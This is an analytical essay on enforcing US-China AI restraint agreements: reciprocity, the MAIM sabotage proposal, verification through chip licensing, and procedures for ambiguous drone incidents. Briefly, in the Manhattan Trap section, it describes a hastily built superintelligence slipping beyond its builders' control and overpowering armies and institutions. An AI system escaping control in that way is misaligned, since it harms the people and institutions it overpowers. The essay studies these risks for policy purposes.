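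The most direct way to reciprocate is to suspend the same limit the other country broke. This works best when the injured country can act quickly, because the cheater then gains little from moving first. Aarne and Petrie make this point about two kinds of AI agreement. If inspectors only check how each country uses its chips, a country that discovers cheating can abandon the limits immediately. But if the chips themselves enforce the rules, a country that has secretly found a way around them could pull ahead while its rival is still trying to unlock its own chips. Stronger enforcement could therefore make cheating more rewarding for a country that manages to get around it.

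Losing access to chips would hurt a country that was training large models, but it would do little to stop that country from using drones with cheap onboard computers. The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China, so it has less to withhold. It could offer to relax some restrictions while China complied, which would give it something to take back after a breach, though American opponents of such sales would probably object.

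Withdrawal is a slow response to cheating if a treaty requires long notice, as the Mine Ban Treaty does. In Gan's example, a six-month wait before restarting would prevent the pause from starting, because the leader would need a window of almost 13 months and has only 12. A treaty could instead allow an injured state to immediately suspend one obligation while the inspections and the hotline continue.

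### Enforcing restraint by sabotage

In 2025, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a scheme that would enforce restraint by threatening sabotage, so rivals would not have to trust each other. The sabotage would start covertly and could escalate to open cyberattacks and then to missile strikes on data centres. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme as a precedent.

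Hendrycks's example of an act that should trigger sabotage is a large fleet of AI systems doing AI research with no human involvement. MIRI objects that this is about as late as a rival could react. AI's share of research may also grow gradually, so no single step would clearly justify an attack.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that most projections allow months or years between fully automated research and superintelligence. They also argue that a threat can deter without a precise line. American generals have suggested that they might respond to a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how severe an attack would have to be.

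A vague line is more dangerous when the evidence is also poor. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold imagines the United States seeing China stockpile advanced chips and attacking what turns out to be a national cloud-computing scheme. The United States could also miss a real breakthrough. Senior American officials were surprised by the efficient model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to superintelligence would create these dangers, with or without MAIM. That is partly true, but a government that plans to attack early has more ways to act on a mistake.

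Sabotage may also fail to stop a project. According to MIRI, Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI developers can restore a damaged model from a saved copy. In the war games that MIRI describes, American and Chinese sabotage slowed both countries' projects but stopped neither.

The RAND political scientist Iskander Rehman and colleagues, quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, raise another problem. A country loses its project whether it gives the project up or continues until a rival wrecks it, so the threat of sabotage gives it little reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even if the country continues. The country would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and its rivals would learn how determined it was.

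But better protection could make the arrangement more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain. Two RAND proposals would rely less on threats. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want to discourage conflict by making the systems behind AI more resilient. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. MAIM depends on data centres staying vulnerable, so a country could not easily pursue both MAIM and resilience.

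Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* puts the chance that MAIM would work as described at about 25%. That figure is the product of a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60% chance that China would then seriously damage American projects, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down. These are one researcher's guesses, but they show how an outcome can be unlikely even when each step it depends on is fairly likely.

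Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM could lead to an agreement, because governments that fear sabotage have a reason to accept inspections. MIRI finds this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat of sabotage but would get them only if the threat had already worked. Setting the red line earlier, at chip factories or large data centres, could avoid this problem but would also restrict many harmless uses of AI.

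MAIM is a poor model for enforcing most military red lines. Bombing a data centre would not remove a forbidden mode from drones an army had already deployed. A narrower threat might work better. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Lonergan (2025) argues that states may find it easier to deter a specific use of AI in a specific situation than to deter the development of a future system. For example, one government could warn another that it would answer any AI attack on its nuclear command network as it would an attack by people.

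### Could verification be enough?

Katzke and Futerman think a treaty on superintelligence would need little enforcement, because a race would defeat its own purpose. In *The Manhattan Trap*, they accept for the sake of argument the two beliefs that make racing attractive: that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this.

If a party cheats to gain a military advantage, its rivals have strong reason to attack before it finishes. The cheater might try to prevent this by keeping the project secret, but such a large project would be very hard to hide. Rivals that can steal its results may keep pace and deny it the advantage, but those that can't have more reason to use force.

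If the leading country finishes anyway, it will have a hastily built system that could defeat every army on Earth, including its own. Only a very sudden leap in ability would produce such an advantage, and a sudden leap would leave the least time to learn how to control the system. Even if the country could control it, the few people in charge could use it to overpower their own democratic institutions.

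If governments understood all this, the race would be an assurance game, and verification would have to reassure them rather than catch every cheat. Katzke and Futerman think this is feasible because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres, which a country could keep separate from the computers its military uses. They would cover drones and cyberweapons in separate agreements, since checking AI in general would be hopeless.

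Their argument depends on what governments want. They assume that states mainly seek to survive, but a leader that expected lasting dominance might value it far more than the present balance of power. Aarne and Petrie give mutual restraint a value of 1 and winning the race a value of V. Losing is worth nothing, and so is a catastrophe, which happens with probability r. If the first country to break the agreement wins with probability q, it does better to comply when:

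V(1 − r)q < 1

If a country valued winning at 1.5 (V) and put the chance of a race ending in catastrophe at 10% (r), it would need about a 74% chance of winning before cheating was worthwhile. With V at 2, a 56% chance would be enough, and with V at 3, it would cheat even with a 50% chance. A leader that valued winning at 3 and gave itself an 80% chance of winning would comply only if it thought a race had more than a 58% chance of ending in catastrophe.

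Fast detection helps by keeping q close to one half, but it can't do much about a government that already has a large lead and thinks it can control what it builds. Katzke and Futerman would reply that such a government has misjudged the danger. They may be right, but an agreement must hold even when some governments are overconfident.

Verification alone is therefore most likely to be enough when the leading country fears the technology or is unsure of its lead. Otherwise, an agreement would also need penalties, as bans on most ordinary weapons would.

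### Accidents, rogue commanders and armed groups

The cases so far involve deliberate cheating, but many incidents would be less clear. Suppose a drone loses contact with its operator, flies over a border and destroys a truck nobody had approved as a target. The software may have failed, a crew may have switched on a forbidden mode, or the government may have ordered a test and prepared an excuse.

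Examining the software may not settle the matter, because AI models are so hard to interpret. Lonergan points out that this makes it harder to say what counts as a deliberate violation. The speed and autonomy of AI weapons also make it harder for governments to reassure each other, because a government may be unable to stop an action it regrets. An escalation like the one that followed the mistaken bombing of London in August 1940 could then happen before either government knew what had gone wrong.

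A single strike without valid approval is weak evidence of intent, but a pattern can be stronger evidence. Suppose an army carries out 2,000 drone strikes a month, and inspectors know from tests that faults leave about 1% of them without a valid approval. They should expect about 20 such strikes a month. Finding 25 would mean little, but 100 would be very hard to explain as bad luck. However, the injured side may not have time to wait for such a count.

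Missing equipment is ambiguous in a similar way. A government might report that it had lost a shipment of AI chips when it had moved them to a secret data centre. Aarne and Petrie suggest designing chips that stop working unless their licence is regularly renewed. If a shipment disappeared, the authorities would stop renewing its licences, and the other side could check that they had stopped. An honest government would lose nothing more by agreeing to this, since its chips were already gone.

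An army could reduce the risk from rogue commanders by requiring headquarters to authorise every software change, so that a crew couldn't switch on a banned mode on its own. If a commander got around this, arresting the commander and grounding the unit would suggest that the government hadn't approved the breach, while a promotion would suggest that it had.

Armed groups outside the agreement create a different problem. If insurgents attack a base with autonomous drones, the army will want every available defence, and its rival may fear that weapons bought for this purpose will later be used against it. An exception for defences that intercept drones would meet much of the army's need. Allowing the army to hunt the insurgents with banned weapons would be much riskier, because it would then have those weapons ready to use against its rival.

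A government could also give banned drones to a friendly militia and deny responsibility for the attacks. The agreement should ban members from supplying such weapons to anyone and treat attacks by forces a member directs as that member's own. Proving who supplied a drone made from civilian parts could still take months.

### How to keep one incident from ending the agreement

Rivals could decide in advance how to handle a suspected breach, before anyone is angry or frightened. For an unexplained drone strike, the procedure might run as follows:

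1. The army that owns the drone notifies the other side within hours, through a hotline like the planned US-China incident channel, and says what it knows.
2. It grounds all drones running the same software. The other side may take precautions, such as moving its forces back or preparing its own suspended systems, but does not attack.
3. A joint team has two weeks to examine the wreckage and the sealed record of the operator's commands. If the owner refuses to cooperate, the other side may treat the strike as deliberate.
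4. The penalty depends on the finding and on the state's record. A first malfunction might require compensation and new tests, while a deliberate breach would let the injured side suspend the same limit for six months.

The deadline matters because an investigation uses up the response window. In Gan's example, a two-month inquiry that had to finish before the leader could restart would shorten the pause as much as a two-month technical delay. Precautions during the inquiry help avoid this, as long as the injured side can easily reverse them if the suspect is innocent.

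Graduated penalties do less damage than abandoning the agreement if an accusation of cheating turns out to be wrong. They are also easier to impose. If the only punishment is to abandon the agreement, a government may ignore small breaches to preserve it, and a rival that expects this can keep committing them. Gan's model has no graduated penalties, because once one country breaks out and the other restarts, neither can return to the pause.

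A penalty can also be too small to deter a state that expects to escape detection most of the time. A two-week inquiry would be too slow after an attack on nuclear command systems, when leaders might have minutes to decide what to do. States would need backup communications and forces that could survive the attack, so that they could wait for an explanation before responding.

For lesser breaches, the rivals could increase the penalty with each repeated incident, even if the state responsible called them all accidents. This would sometimes punish an army that was merely careless or unlucky, but it would give every army a reason to fix its faults.
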